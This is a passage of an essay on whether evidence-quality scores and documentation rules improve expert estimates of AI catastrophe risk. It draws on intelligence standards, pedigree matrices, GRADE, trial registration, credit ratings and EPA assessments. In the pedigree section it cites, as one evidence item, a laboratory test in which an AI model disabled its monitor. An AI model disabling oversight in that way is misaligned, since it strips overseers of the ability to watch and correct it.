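The rating scale has three grades for the accuracy standard, "unclear", "conditioned" and "unconditioned", which describe how plainly an analyst has stated a judgment. A confident forecast that turns out to be false can therefore get the top grade. Even if ODNI used this grade routinely, it would not show whether analysts' judgments were correct.

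ODNI has sometimes checked accuracy separately. For the 2015 financial year, it found that 87% of the intelligence community's judgments about the future "tested accurate". That figure alone is weak evidence of skill, because analysts who mostly predict that things will stay the same can also be right most of the time. The reviewers also found 45% of all judgments unclear, and they did not examine whether reports that followed the standards were more accurate.

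Faults in an assessment's process are easier to establish than errors in its conclusions. In a review released in July, the CIA (2025) criticised, among other things, the compressed timeline of the intelligence community's assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Haste is a good reason to re-examine an assessment, but a rushed assessment may still be correct.

Measuring accuracy is hard, as British officials found in 1951 when they reviewed 36 assessments of communist intentions. They judged 25 correct, three incorrect and eight "not yet proved incorrect". Some assessments were so hedged that they were difficult to judge. The count also left out the worst failures, because analysts had not foreseen the Berlin blockade or North Korea's attack on the South.

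David Mandel and Alan Barnes studied forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found that about 80% were clear enough to score for accuracy. Agencies could raise that share by asking analysts for numerical probabilities and exact deadlines.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest testing whether analysts whose supervisors rate them higher for following good process go on to make more accurate forecasts. Agencies already have these ratings, but supervisors may give better ones to analysts they agree with. Even a strong correlation would not show that enforcing the standards helps. In the tournament, people graded on the habits of accurate forecasters did not become more accurate.

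An experiment would be more convincing. An agency could randomly assign some teams to strict grading on the standards and others to light grading, then compare their accuracy on questions whose answers will be known within a year. It could not easily exempt any team altogether, because ICD 203 applies to every analytic report, but comparing strict with light grading would still show whether more enforcement is worth the effort.

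## Do scores for evidence quality add information or false precision?

Reviewers can also grade the evidence behind a single number rather than a whole report. A probability of 10% looks the same whether it comes from thousands of insurance claims or a hunch, and a score can show readers which it is. But a score can make a guess look like a measurement, especially when an institution uses the score to calculate an error margin.

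### A number and its pedigree

The philosophers Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed the best-known scheme in their 1990 book *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy*. They called it NUSAP, after the five things they wanted scientists to state: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree.

PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, explains each part in its guidance. The numeral is usually an ordinary number, and the unit may include a date, as with prices in 2020 euros. The spread shows how far the value might vary. The assessment is a judgment in words, such as "optimistic" or "pessimistic". The pedigree describes how people produced the number. An expert might write "10%, by 2100, give or take a factor of three, perhaps pessimistic", and then add the pedigree.

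To score a pedigree, experts compare the evidence with a table of descriptions. Different kinds of information need different tables. PBL gives this one, shortened here, for data on emissions:

| Score | Closeness to the quantity of interest | Empirical basis | Method | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Exact measure | Controlled experiments, large direct samples | Best practice in an established discipline | Independent measurements of the same thing over a long period |
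| 3 | Good measure | Field data, small direct samples | Reliable and common, or best practice in a young discipline | Independent measurements of something closely related |
| 2 | Well correlated, but a different thing | Models, indirect measurements | Acceptable, but with limited consensus | Measurements that are not independent |
| 1 | Weakly correlated | Educated guesses | Preliminary | Weak and very indirect |
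| 0 | Not clearly related | Crude speculation | No visible rigour | None |

The record for "10% by 2100" includes a laboratory test in which a model disabled its monitor. The test might score 3 for its empirical basis, 2 for its method, 1 for closeness, because disabling a monitor in a laboratory is very different from killing a tenth of humanity, and 0 for validation if nobody has repeated it. PBL's overall measure of strength divides the total by the highest possible total, which gives 6 ÷ 16, or 0.38. The separate scores are more useful than the 0.38 because the zero shows that somebody should repeat the experiment.

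When several experts score the same evidence, PBL suggests plotting their lowest and highest scores on each criterion instead of averaging them. If one expert gives the method a 4 and another gives it a 1, the gap on the chart is a reason for them to discuss their scores.

PBL also compares the strength of each input with how much it adds to the uncertainty of the result. Weak evidence matters little if the answer hardly depends on it. The expert's private knowledge moved her estimate only from 8% to 10%, but her starting point could have been anywhere from 2% to 10%, depending on how likely she thought rapid AI progress was. She gave rapid progress an even chance without citing evidence, so she should work on that assumption first.

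In all these uses, a score prompts people to look harder at something. In *Data quality management for life cycle inventories*, Weidema and Wesnæs (1996) scored the data on the energy needed to make a kilogram of rye bread. They similarly suggested that researchers could use the scores to improve data collection while a study was under way.

### Turning scores into error margins

Weidema and Wesnæs worked in life-cycle assessment, which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. Practitioners later also used the scores to estimate error. Many figures in ecoinvent, a widely used database, come from a single source with no indication of how far off they might be. ecoinvent therefore scores each figure on five criteria, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and converts the scores into an error margin.

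GHG Protocol's *Quantitative Inventory Uncertainty*, a guide for companies that report greenhouse gas emissions, gives a version of the formula adapted from an earlier edition of ecoinvent:

F = exp √[(ln U₁)² + (ln U₂)² + (ln U₃)² + (ln U₄)² + (ln U₅)² + (ln U_b)²]

Each factor from U₁ to U₅ depends on the rating for one criterion. A factor of 1 adds no uncertainty, and a larger factor adds more. U_b is a basic factor for the type of data, which applies even if every rating is perfect. The 95% interval runs from the estimate divided by F to the estimate multiplied by F. Squaring the logarithms before adding them assumes that the errors are independent and so partly cancel out.

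Suppose a company estimates that the electricity for one of its products causes 100 kg of emissions. The GHG Protocol has four ratings, from "very good" to "poor". This example uses the protocol's factors, but the ratings are invented.

| Criterion | Rating | Factor | Squared logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Good | 1.10 | 0.0091 |
| Completeness | Good | 1.05 | 0.0024 |
| Age of data | Fair | 1.20 | 0.0332 |
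| Geography | Good | 1.02 | 0.0004 |
| Technology | Good | 1.20 | 0.0332 |
| Basic factor for electricity | | 1.05 | 0.0024 |

The last column adds up to 0.0807. Its square root is 0.284, so F is 1.33 and the interval runs from 75 to 133 kg.

If a second rater thinks the data on technology are only "fair", that factor rises from 1.20 to 1.50. F becomes 1.58, and the interval widens by about two-thirds, to 63 to 158 kg. But if the raters disagree by one step about geography instead, each end of the interval moves by less than half a kilogram.

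Scorers often disagree by one step. Weidema (1998), in *Multi-user test of the Data Quality Matrix for product life cycle inventory*, had seven people score the same ten datasets. They agreed on most scores and usually chose neighbouring ones when they differed. This is good agreement for a scheme of this kind, but neighbouring scores can still produce very different intervals, as in the electricity example.

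In GHG Protocol's example, a toner cartridge causes 155 kg of emissions over its life, with an interval of 141 to 170 kg. A reader could easily mistake those limits for measurements, although they come from verbal ratings and factors based on expert judgment. GHG Protocol reduces this danger by telling companies to publish the ratings with the result. It also tells them to rate data "poor" when they know too little to judge. This is cautious, but it means that a wide interval may reflect missing paperwork instead of bad data.

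The conversion also conflicts with the theory behind NUSAP. PBL lists assuming that pedigree and spread go together as a typical pitfall, since the two are in principle independent. Rainfall can vary widely in a place with excellent records, and ten experts who have all read the same weak survey may all guess close to 10%. ecoinvent can reply that users might treat a figure without a margin as exact, and that a rough margin is better than none if badly scored data do tend to be further off, which researchers can check.

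### Checking the factors against data

ecoinvent paid for such a check. As Ciroth, Muller and colleagues (2013), in *Empirically based uncertainty factors for the pedigree matrix in ecoinvent*, point out, the original factors came from expert judgment with no documented basis in data. The researchers looked for data from outside ecoinvent and measured how much more the figures varied as their quality fell. For the age criterion, for example, they took recent figures on vehicle emissions, added older and older ones, and calculated how much the spread grew. The ratio of the new spread to the original one became the factor.

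The table compares the two sets of factors for a score of 4, the second worst. The judgment-based factors come from ecoinvent's guideline, converted to the form used in the formula above.

| Criterion | Factor from expert judgment | Factor from data |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 1.20 | 1.69 |
| Completeness | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| Age of data | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Geography | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Technology | 1.49 | 2.08 |

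Ciroth's (2013) slides on the project, *Refining the pedigree matrix approach in ecoinvent*, describe the new factors as "different, but not very different" from the old ones. That is fair for completeness and age, where the experts had guessed almost exactly right. But for a figure of 100 that scores 4 on every criterion and has a basic factor of 1.05, the old, judgment-based factors give an interval of 61 to 163, while the new, data-based factors give 40 to 253. The true gap may be even larger, because the old factors describe a 95% range, while the new ones compare standard deviations, which are narrower. ecoinvent warned in its guideline that its factors for reliability and technology might be too low.

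The study supports the order of the scores. On every criterion, the factor rose with each worse score that the researchers had data for. So a reader who knows only that one figure scored 2 and another scored 4 has some reason to trust the first more.

The size of each factor is much less certain, because it depends on which data the researchers used. A score of 3 for geography produced a factor of 1.02 or 1.03 in a comparison of two vehicle emission models, 1.08 in a register of pollutants and 1.48 in North American transport statistics. The summary gives only 1.08. As data aged, the spread grew far more for lead and sulphur dioxide than for most other pollutants, probably because governments had forced lead out of petrol and sulphur out of fuel. A fifteen-year-old figure could be useless for lead but still good for another pollutant, yet both would get the same score.

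Some factors were based on very little evidence. The completeness factor came from a study of yoghurt cups. For reliability, completeness and geography, the researchers had no factor for the worst score, which ecoinvent uses by default.

Ciroth also notes that the criteria overlap. A 1990 figure for cars is out of date partly because cars have changed since then, so it may lose marks for both age and technology. The formula treats these as independent problems and can count the same problem twice.

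ecoinvent acknowledges that its calculation leaves out other errors, including those from unsuitable models and human mistakes. In an earlier report on the project, Ciroth (2012) found an entry in the database with a score of 13 on a scale that stops at 5. In *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, Bokulich and Parker argue more generally that estimates of uncertainty are themselves fallible. A small stated uncertainty doesn't guarantee a small error, since someone may have missed a source of error.

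Bokulich and Parker think estimates of uncertainty can improve over time, and that people should judge them by whether they are good enough for a particular purpose. By that standard, ecoinvent's margins may be good enough for deciding which data to collect next, but too rough to settle a close comparison between two products.

### What the people who score think

Practitioners of life cycle assessment (LCA) disagree about using pedigree scores to estimate uncertainty. Qin, Cucurachi and Suh (2020), in *Perceived uncertainties of characterization in LCA*, invited 197 practitioners to take a survey, and 47 responded. Of these, 49% approved of the method and 26% disapproved. Disapproval was much more common among respondents who knew the method and had at least six years' experience in the field (38%) than among the rest (5%). Critics mostly objected that the method lacked empirical support,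 while supporters said there was often nothing better.

A vote can't show whether the margins are accurate, but the survey also tested whether practitioners understood the scale. Respondents were given the geometric standard deviation of American men's heights and estimated the same measure, where 1 means no variation, for men's weights. The right answer was 1.07, but the typical answer was about 1.19, which implies more than twice as much variation. People who work with these numbers professionally had a poor feel for them, so there is little reason to expect a panel of AI experts to choose good factors by intuition.

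PBL lists two more pitfalls that would affect an expert on AI risk. People have a motive to give high scores to numbers that they or their institutes produced. PBL's remedy is an open process with a trained facilitator, which costs more than letting authors fill in their own tables. Readers may also take a low score as a sign of bad work, when it often reflects the limits of a whole field. Nobody can validate a probability of AI catastrophe against past catastrophes, so even the most careful expert would get a 0 for validation.

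### Confidence ratings in climate reports

Ratings can be given in words, which suggest less precision than numbers. The IPCC attaches a confidence rating, from "very low" to "very high", to many of its findings. Under its 2010 guidance, the rating depends on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and its level of agreement (low, medium or high). A finding can also have a probability, so authors might say with only medium confidence that something is likely.

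The guidance sets no fixed rule for combining evidence and agreement. Two teams could describe the evidence in the same words and still choose different confidence ratings. This leaves room for expertise, but a reader can't work out how much evidence a "medium" rating represents unless the team explains it.

IPCC authors had already applied an earlier version of the scale inconsistently. The InterAcademy Council, which represents national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010 and found that some authors in the previous round had reported high confidence in statements with little evidence. Others had made statements so vague that they were hard to refute, which allowed them to report high confidence in those too. A vague statement such as "Some regions will face more water stress" deserves more confidence than a forecast for one river in 2050, but it is less useful.

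The 2010 guidance was partly a response to this criticism, but it didn't end the confusion. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, examined three later IPCC reports, interviewed authors, and found that they still interpreted parts of the system differently. It is hard to say how much this affects the ratings, because the IPCC normally has one team assess each finding. Researchers could test this directly by giving two teams the same evidence and comparing their ratings, as others have done with intelligence reports.

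### Medical grades and later evidence

Medical researchers have tested ratings of evidence quality, including whether they predict anything. Many medical organisations use the GRADE system, which rates the evidence on a question as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high", and raters lower the grade for problems such as bias, conflicting results or too few patients.

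A structured scale can make people agree much more when they rate evidence. In *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence of quantitative evidence syntheses*, Mustafa and colleagues (2013) had 25 people rate the evidence on 16 medical outcomes. When the raters gave only an overall impression, the reliability of their ratings was about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they followed GRADE, a structured scale, it rose to 0.66 among students and 0.72 among members of the group that develops GRADE.

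However, these raters had trained on GRADE beforehand, and agreement also depends on the kind of evidence. Berkman and colleagues (2013) tested a closely related system and found that experienced reviewers could reach very different conclusions from the same evidence, especially when it was complex. The reviewers agreed more when they could combine similar trials in one statistical analysis than when they had to rely on their own judgment. Evidence about AI catastrophe, which mixes laboratory tests, surveys and arguments, is much more like the evidence they disagreed about.

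Even raters who agree may be wrong about how far to trust the evidence. If the grades are informative, new studies should overturn highly graded findings less often than poorly graded ones. Gartlehner and colleagues (2015), in *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*, tested this with medical questions that already had high-quality answers from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. They prepared 160 documents with evidence of varying quality on these questions, had professional reviewers grade them, and checked whether each document's estimate matched Cochrane's answer.

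The grades hardly helped predict which estimates would hold up. Picking the better-graded of two estimates, only one of which held up, would be right about 57% of the time (counting ties as half right), compared with 50% for a coin toss. Highly graded estimates held up less often than users of the system expected, and poorly graded ones held up more often.

The test may be somewhat unfair to GRADE, because it covered only questions that researchers eventually answered well. Poor evidence may be less stable on questions that never get good evidence. Gartlehner and colleagues also used a version of GRADE adapted for a US government programme, and other versions might do better.

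Later work was slightly more favourable. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2022) found that high-quality evidence in Cochrane reviews changed less often than low-quality evidence. But estimated treatment effects were not systematically larger or smaller when the evidence was poor. A low grade therefore suggests that the conclusion might change, but a reader can't use it to judge whether the current estimate is too high or too low.

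Evidence grades in medicine are only weakly linked to later results, even with thousands of trials to check them against. The grades are still useful to someone deciding whether to wait for more research, but they give little support to a formula that turns each grade into an exact margin. Nobody has a comparable body of results for checking grades of evidence about AI catastrophe.

### Would rounding be more honest?

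One might think that experts should give rounder numbers or use only words when the evidence is weak. An expert who says 12% seems to claim that she can tell 12% from 10%. On this view, a form that asks for a percentage creates false precision.

Friedman, Baker, Mellers and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested whether precise probabilities carry information, using 888,328 forecasts of world events from the tournament sponsored by IARPA. They rounded the forecasts into broad categories, including the seven that ICD 203 recommends to intelligence analysts. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. This would not have happened if the finer distinctions had been mere noise.

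Under ICD 203, 6% and 19% both count as "very unlikely", which covers 5% to 20%. Suppose a forecaster says 6% for some events and 19% for others, and is right about how often each kind happens. Replacing both figures with the middle of the range, 12.5%, worsens her average Brier score by 2 × 0.065², or about 0.008. The loss is small but unnecessary, since she could already tell the two kinds of event apart.

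The result is strong evidence against the claim that numerical forecasts of politics are always falsely precise. It also held for longer-term questions and did not depend on extreme probabilities. But even the longest questions closed soon enough for the researchers to score them. For the probability that matters most, an expert on AI catastrophe has neither the forecasters' feedback nor their record of similar events, so the digits in her estimate may contain much less information than the digits in theirs.

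Researchers can't test whether rounding makes an expert's estimates of unprecedented catastrophes less accurate. Telling a true rate of 10% from one of 12.5% with reasonable confidence would take roughly a thousand comparable events, and there are none. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, also barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. If the true chance is 1% and an expert says 0.1%, her expected score worsens by only 0.00016, although she has understated the risk tenfold. A study that used this score could therefore make rounding look almost harmless for the probabilities where it would mislead a government most.

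The expert would still do better to keep the digits in her working and state a range next to the final figure, so that readers don't think 10% rules out 12%. Her recorded running estimates were 6%, 9%, 8% and 10%. Rounded to the nearest 5%, they become 5%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and a reader can no longer see that government action lowered her estimate or that her private knowledge raised it.

An expert can check roughly how precise her probability estimates are by having a colleague ask for the same one a month later, without showing her the earlier answer or any new evidence. If she first said 10% and now says 6% or 15%, she has no reason to insist on 10% rather than 12%. If she says 10% again, she may only have remembered it.

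## Which estimates stop being published when records are compulsory?

A documentation requirement can change the average published estimate even if no expert's judgment changes. Some experts will find the record too much trouble and stop publishing their estimates, and those who continue may not be typical.

### Ten experts who never change their minds

In an invented example, ten experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. All ten publish, and the mean is 13.6%. Then the institution collecting the estimates announces that it will accept only those with a full evidence record.

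The experts who drop out are those who find the record hard to produce. The low estimates may rest on surveys and past accident rates, which take an afternoon to cite, while the high ones rest on long, unpublished arguments. If only the six experts with the lowest estimates can document them easily, the published mean falls to 4.3%. Alternatively, a record may take weeks, and only experts with an institution behind them may have the time. If four such experts remain, two at AI companies who estimate 1% and 2% and two at campaign groups who estimate 30% and 50%, the mean rises to 20.8%.

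| Who publishes | Estimates | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 30, 50 | 13.6% | 7.5% |
| The six with cheap records | 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 10 | 4.3% | 4% |
| The four with institutional support | 1, 2, 30, 50 | 20.8% | 16% |

The mean falls by two-thirds in one case and rises by half in the other, although nobody has changed their mind. This is a selection effect, meaning that the published estimates change only because of who publishes. Reporting the median doesn't solve the problem, since the median nearly halves in one case and more than doubles in the other.

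### Separating revision from selection

A simple identity splits the change in the published mean into two parts. Call the mean before the rule B. Of the experts who published then, a share p stops. Their old estimates had a mean of L. The experts who continue had an old mean of S and now have a new mean of S′. Then:

S′ − B = (S′ − S) + p × (S − L)

The first part is revision by the experts who still publish, and the second is the selection effect of other experts leaving. The formula holds for any numbers because B is the weighted average (1 − p) × S + p × L.

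When only the six experts with the lowest estimates continue, S is 4.3%, L is 27.5% and p is 0.4. None of the experts has revised an estimate, so the first part is zero. The second part is 0.4 × (4.3 − 27.5), or −9.3 points, which accounts for the whole fall from 13.6% to 4.3%.

Now suppose that writing the records makes each of the six more worried, and each raises her estimate by two points. The published mean is then 6.3%, 7.3 points lower than before. A newspaper would report that experts had become less worried, even though everyone who still publishes has raised her estimate. The identity splits this change into +2.0 points from revision and −9.3 points from selection. If new experts also join, and they make up a share q of those who now publish and their mean estimate is N, the formula needs another term, q × (N − S′).

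To use the identity, an institution needs each expert's estimate from before the rule, the later estimates on the same question, and a name or code that links the two. Two anonymous surveys give only the overall mean of each. If the institution introduces the rule with its first survey, it has no earlier estimates and can't measure the effect.

Even with perfect data, the revision term covers only what experts publish. An expert who lowers her published figure to stay out of trouble will appear to have changed her mind. To tell the difference, the institution would also have to ask for her estimate in confidence.

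### Heart trials that had to name their main outcome

Compulsory records can also correct an existing selection effect. A medical trial usually measures several outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure, and researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards can pick one that showed a benefit. Suppose a drug does nothing and the researchers measure ten unrelated outcomes. By the usual statistical standard, each outcome has a 2.5% chance of showing a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

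A US law of 1997 created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register in which researchers state a trial's main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared trials from before and after researchers began using the register. It covered 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government body.

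| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Significant benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |

In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have reported a success in 12 to 14 of the trials, or 48% to 56%. That is close to the earlier period's success rate of 57%, which is the best reason to think that registration caused the difference between the two periods.

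Deaths from any cause are also useful evidence, because researchers have little freedom to redefine them. When Kaplan and Irvin pooled the trials, neither the earlier nor the later ones showed an effect on deaths. So the treatments tested before 2000 may have been no better than the later ones, though many of the early trials were too small to detect a change in deaths.

Kaplan and Irvin also checked whether the later trials more often compared new drugs with effective old ones instead of placebos, but the share with placebos hardly changed (60% before and 64% after). Other causes are harder to rule out, since ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the NHLBI had become directly involved in nearly 80% of trials. Researchers registered every later trial before publication and none of the earlier ones, so the data can't separate the effect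 of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall.

Registration did not always come before the research. Twelve of the 25 later trials had received funding before the 1997 law, so their researchers can have registered only when the work was already under way. Registering could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end.

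Comparing registered and unregistered trials within one sample partly avoids the problem of dates. In *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) had a favourable main result, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). This fits Kaplan and Irvin's explanation, although researchers who skip registration may also run weaker trials. Favourable results were also less common in trials that researchers registered before measuring the main outcome (64%) than in those they registered later or not at all (76%), but by the analysis's own standard that difference could be due to chance.

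The registered heart trials mostly show researchers losing the freedom to choose among results, rather than unpublished trials coming to light. Kaplan and Irvin deliberately picked large trials because researchers publish nearly all of them. Across all trials, many results stay off the register. According to *Update on the clinical trial landscape*, 36% of completed trials from 2007, the year the register began to accept results, had posted them there, up from between 8.7% and 24.5% in earlier years. Researchers may have published some of the others in journals. Even when no result is posted, an outsider can learn from the entry that a trial took place and whom to ask about it.

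### Credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, and agencies reach it partly by expert judgment. After highly rated mortgage products defaulted in 2007 and 2008, the US Congress increased the agencies' liability in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Investors who sued over a bad rating had previously needed to prove that the agency knew it was false or recklessly ignored whether it was accurate. Under the act, they need only show that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate reasonably. This presumably made the agencies' research records more important to them, but the change was mainly to liability, so it is only a partial guide to the effects of documentation requirements.

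Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings*, tested whether ratings improved. They compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act, using data from 2006 to 2012 and adjusting for differences between companies and for the state of the economy. The odds that a bond was rated "junk" (below investment grade) were 1.19 times as high after the act. If 30 in 100 bonds had been junk before, about 34 would be afterwards.

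Investors also reacted less to an agency's downgrade of a company after the act. The average fall in the company's bond price shrank from 1.02% to 0.65%, and the fall in its share price shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Reactions to upgrades did not change, which suggests that investors had come to see many downgrades as a sign of the agencies' caution rather than as new information about the company.

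Dimitrov and colleagues also report that the odds of a false warning, which they define as a junk rating on a bond that does not default within a year, rose 1.84 times. This is weaker evidence than the market reactions. A junk rating means higher risk, and a bond can deserve one without defaulting within a year, so many of these warnings may have been fair.

Their explanation is that an agency can expect a lawsuit if it gives a good rating to a company that then collapses, but not if it gives a poor rating to a company that survives. The effects were larger in industries where Fitch, the smallest of the three main agencies, had little business. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more future income to protect in those industries, and the odds of a junk rating rose 2.27 times.

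The financial crisis might have made agencies more cautious even without the act, but Dimitrov and colleagues found no similar shift around the 2001 recession in the industries where Fitch was weak, and the effects grew as the act's passage became more certain. Tougher regulation doesn't always have this result. They cite a study by Cheng and Neamtiu, which found that ratings became more accurate and downgrades more timely after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US rules on company accounts.

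Most of this change would count as revision in the identity, because the agencies kept publishing ratings but lowered them. Another part of the act led them to withhold ratings, by making them liable as experts for any rating that a company quoted, with their consent, in the documents it filed to sell new securities. The agencies refused consent. The market for asset-backed securities, which are bonds backed by pools of loans, froze, and the Securities and Exchange Commission suspended the rule for those securities. It kept the rule for corporate bonds, so the agencies' ratings stayed out of those filings.

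Some of the ratings that disappear may have had little value. Companies whose two main ratings fell on opposite sides of the line between investment grade and junk used to pay for a third, typically from Fitch, which could get them classed as investment grade. *The Game Changer* (2021) found that companies near the line sought fewer third ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act, and interprets this as limiting companies' strategic use of ratings. But caution also harms people who never see the rating file. *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk* (Arthur and Rabarison, 2021) estimates that companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less after the act than similar companies with no rating.

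### Chemicals waiting for an assessment

Estimates can also go unpublished because documenting them fully takes too long. Since 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has run the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), which assesses the health effects of lifelong exposure to chemicals. A typical assessment includes a daily dose that is unlikely to harm anyone. Officials across the United States, and some abroad, use these figures to set limits and plan clean-ups.

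In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed EPA's draft assessment of formaldehyde. The Council told EPA to explain more fully how staff in its IRIS programme searched for studies, judged and weighed them, chose which ones to calculate from, and did the calculations. If this demand slowed the programme, its output should have fallen after 2011.

| Period | Assessments completed |
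|---|---|
| Fiscal years 2006 and 2007 together | 4 |
| Fiscal year 2011 | 4 (goal: 20) |
| Fiscal year 2012 | 4 (goal: 40) |
| Two years to February 2014 | 7 |
| December 2018 to August 2020 | 0 |

The figures for 2011 and 2012 come from *Chemical Assessments* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report shows output of 2 to 11 assessments a year from 2002 to 2012. *GlobalChem* (2014), from the chemical industry news publisher ICIS, is the source for the seven assessments that followed, over a period that overlaps with fiscal 2012.

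Output was already low before the review and did not clearly fall after it. In an earlier audit, GAO had found 70 unfinished assessments. It blamed new reviews by the White House budget office and other agencies, as well as EPA managers who postponed work to wait for new research. One delay could force staff to repeat much of the process. *GAO Releases New Report on IRIS*, by the advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform, describes a later audit in which 14 assessments were on hold for lack of resources.

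Politics is the best explanation for the halt after 2018. According to GAO's *Chemical Assessments* (2019), the EPA Administrator's office told IRIS officials in June 2018 to release nothing without a formal request from the head of another EPA office. Managers later assigned 28 of the roughly 30 IRIS staff to spend a quarter to half of their time on other chemical work, and in December they cut the list of ongoing assessments from 22 to 13. By August 2020, no ongoing assessment had moved to the next step since that December, according to a GAO finding cited in *EPA Unjustifiably Delays Release of Toxic Chemical Assessments* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

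IRIS therefore doesn't show whether the 2011 demand for documentation caused delay, because staff might have finished more assessments without it. For one assessment, contractors spent over 200 hours sorting and cataloguing 1,200 studies by hand. With software that learns which studies are relevant, EPA staff later screened almost 5,500 in about 30 hours. The two jobs differed, but the gap is so large that better tools must have removed much of the burden.

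EPA also found ways to write less. It reorganised the assessments around summaries and tables of evidence, and EPA (2015) reports that it cut text to make them clearer. In 2017 it began to limit some assessments to what a particular office needed, such as the effects of breathing a chemical but not of swallowing it. Three narrower pieces of work took about four, seven and nine months, where a full assessment typically takes several years. One was an update, one answered a request for a correction, and the third still had to go through public comment, so the comparison overstates how much time the new method saves.

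While they wait, other offices still have to make decisions. EPA's Office of Water sometimes produces its own assessments to meet legal deadlines. Staff who clean up polluted sites use provisional values, which outside scientists review but which don't go through the same public process. A demanding standard for one source can thus push users towards less documented sources. In the ten-expert example, a minister who finds only a few documented estimates may turn to whatever an adviser remembers reading.

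For some chemicals, IRIS publishes no number. The EPA office that deals with leaking underground fuel tanks wanted a safe dose for iso-octane, a component of petrol, and colleagues had nominated the chemical in 2005, 2007 and 2011. IRIS described its hazards in 2007 but gave no safe dose, because nobody had done the necessary studies. GAO reports that there was still no process to get them done. Refusing to guess avoids false precision, but the office still had to decide how clean the soil should be without a figure from IRIS.

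### The price of a full record

IRIS's budget also gives a rough idea of what heavy documentation costs in a process with several rounds of outside review. It has been about $38 million a year since fiscal 2013, according to EHS Daily Advisor, a trade publication. At seven assessments in two years, that is nearly $11 million for each one completed. This figure overstates the cost of an assessment because the budget also paid for work on dozens of unfinished ones, and it includes the science as well as the paperwork.

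Earthquake risk at nuclear plants is closer to the case of AI, because the data are too sparse to replace expert judgment. In 1989, two large studies by the Electric Power Research Institute and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory gave different risks for the same plants in the eastern United States, because the teams had questioned their experts and combined the answers differently. The nuclear regulator, the Department of Energy and the institute then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to recommend a better method. The committee deliberated for four years before publishing its guidelines in 1997, according to *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009).

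The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* describe four levels of study, each more complex and expensive than the last. A Level 3 study includes workshops on the available data, on rival models and on early results, and a review panel follows the work throughout. The final report covers the process, the data considered, each part of the models, and instructions for using the results.

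This money buys a sponsor some protection against selection. The experts must represent their own views and the range of views that the wider technical community would hold if it had done the study. In the ten-expert example, a SSHAC team of the six experts with the lowest estimates would have to find out why other people say 30% or 50%, and give those views appropriate weight. That could bring the published figure much closer to 13.6%. However, Hanks and colleagues point out that the guidelines provide no way to measure whether a team has captured the community's views.

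The method also has the sponsor pay for the record. An individual expert who spends two weeks on a record, by contrast, uses her own time, mostly for her readers' benefit. She may reasonably decide not to publish, even if her estimate would be worth far more than two weeks' work to the people who need it.

### When a mandate reveals and when it silences

If Kaplan and Irvin are right, registration worked well for heart trials because researchers committed to a main outcome before they knew the result, and so could not quietly replace it if it was disappointing. Registration also cost little compared with the trials, which each cost more than $500,000 a year.

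An expert on AI risk already knows her estimate when she decides whether to document it. If the rule only forbids publishing without a record, she can comply by publishing nothing. She has the most reason to do so if the record takes a lot of work to produce, if people would blame her for erring in one direction but not the other, or if her estimate rests on experience she can't cite. None of these reasons means that her estimate is worse than those that are published.

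An institution can show readers how many estimates are missing by naming the experts it plans to ask in advance and reporting how many decline. In the ten-expert example, readers would see six estimates with a mean of 4.3% and know that four were missing. Since a probability is between 0% and 100%, the mean of all ten could be anywhere from 2.6% to 42.6%. That range is too wide to guide a decision, but reporting it would help keep readers from treating 4.3% as the view of the whole group.

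The institution would do better to ask all ten experts for only a number before asking anyone for a record. Giving a number takes each expert a minute and exposes her to little blame if she trusts the institution to publish only the average. Readers would learn that all ten estimates average 13.6% and the documented ones average 4.3%. They could still give more weight to the documented estimates, but they would know which way the requirement had shifted the published average.

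## What records stand behind AI risk estimates today?

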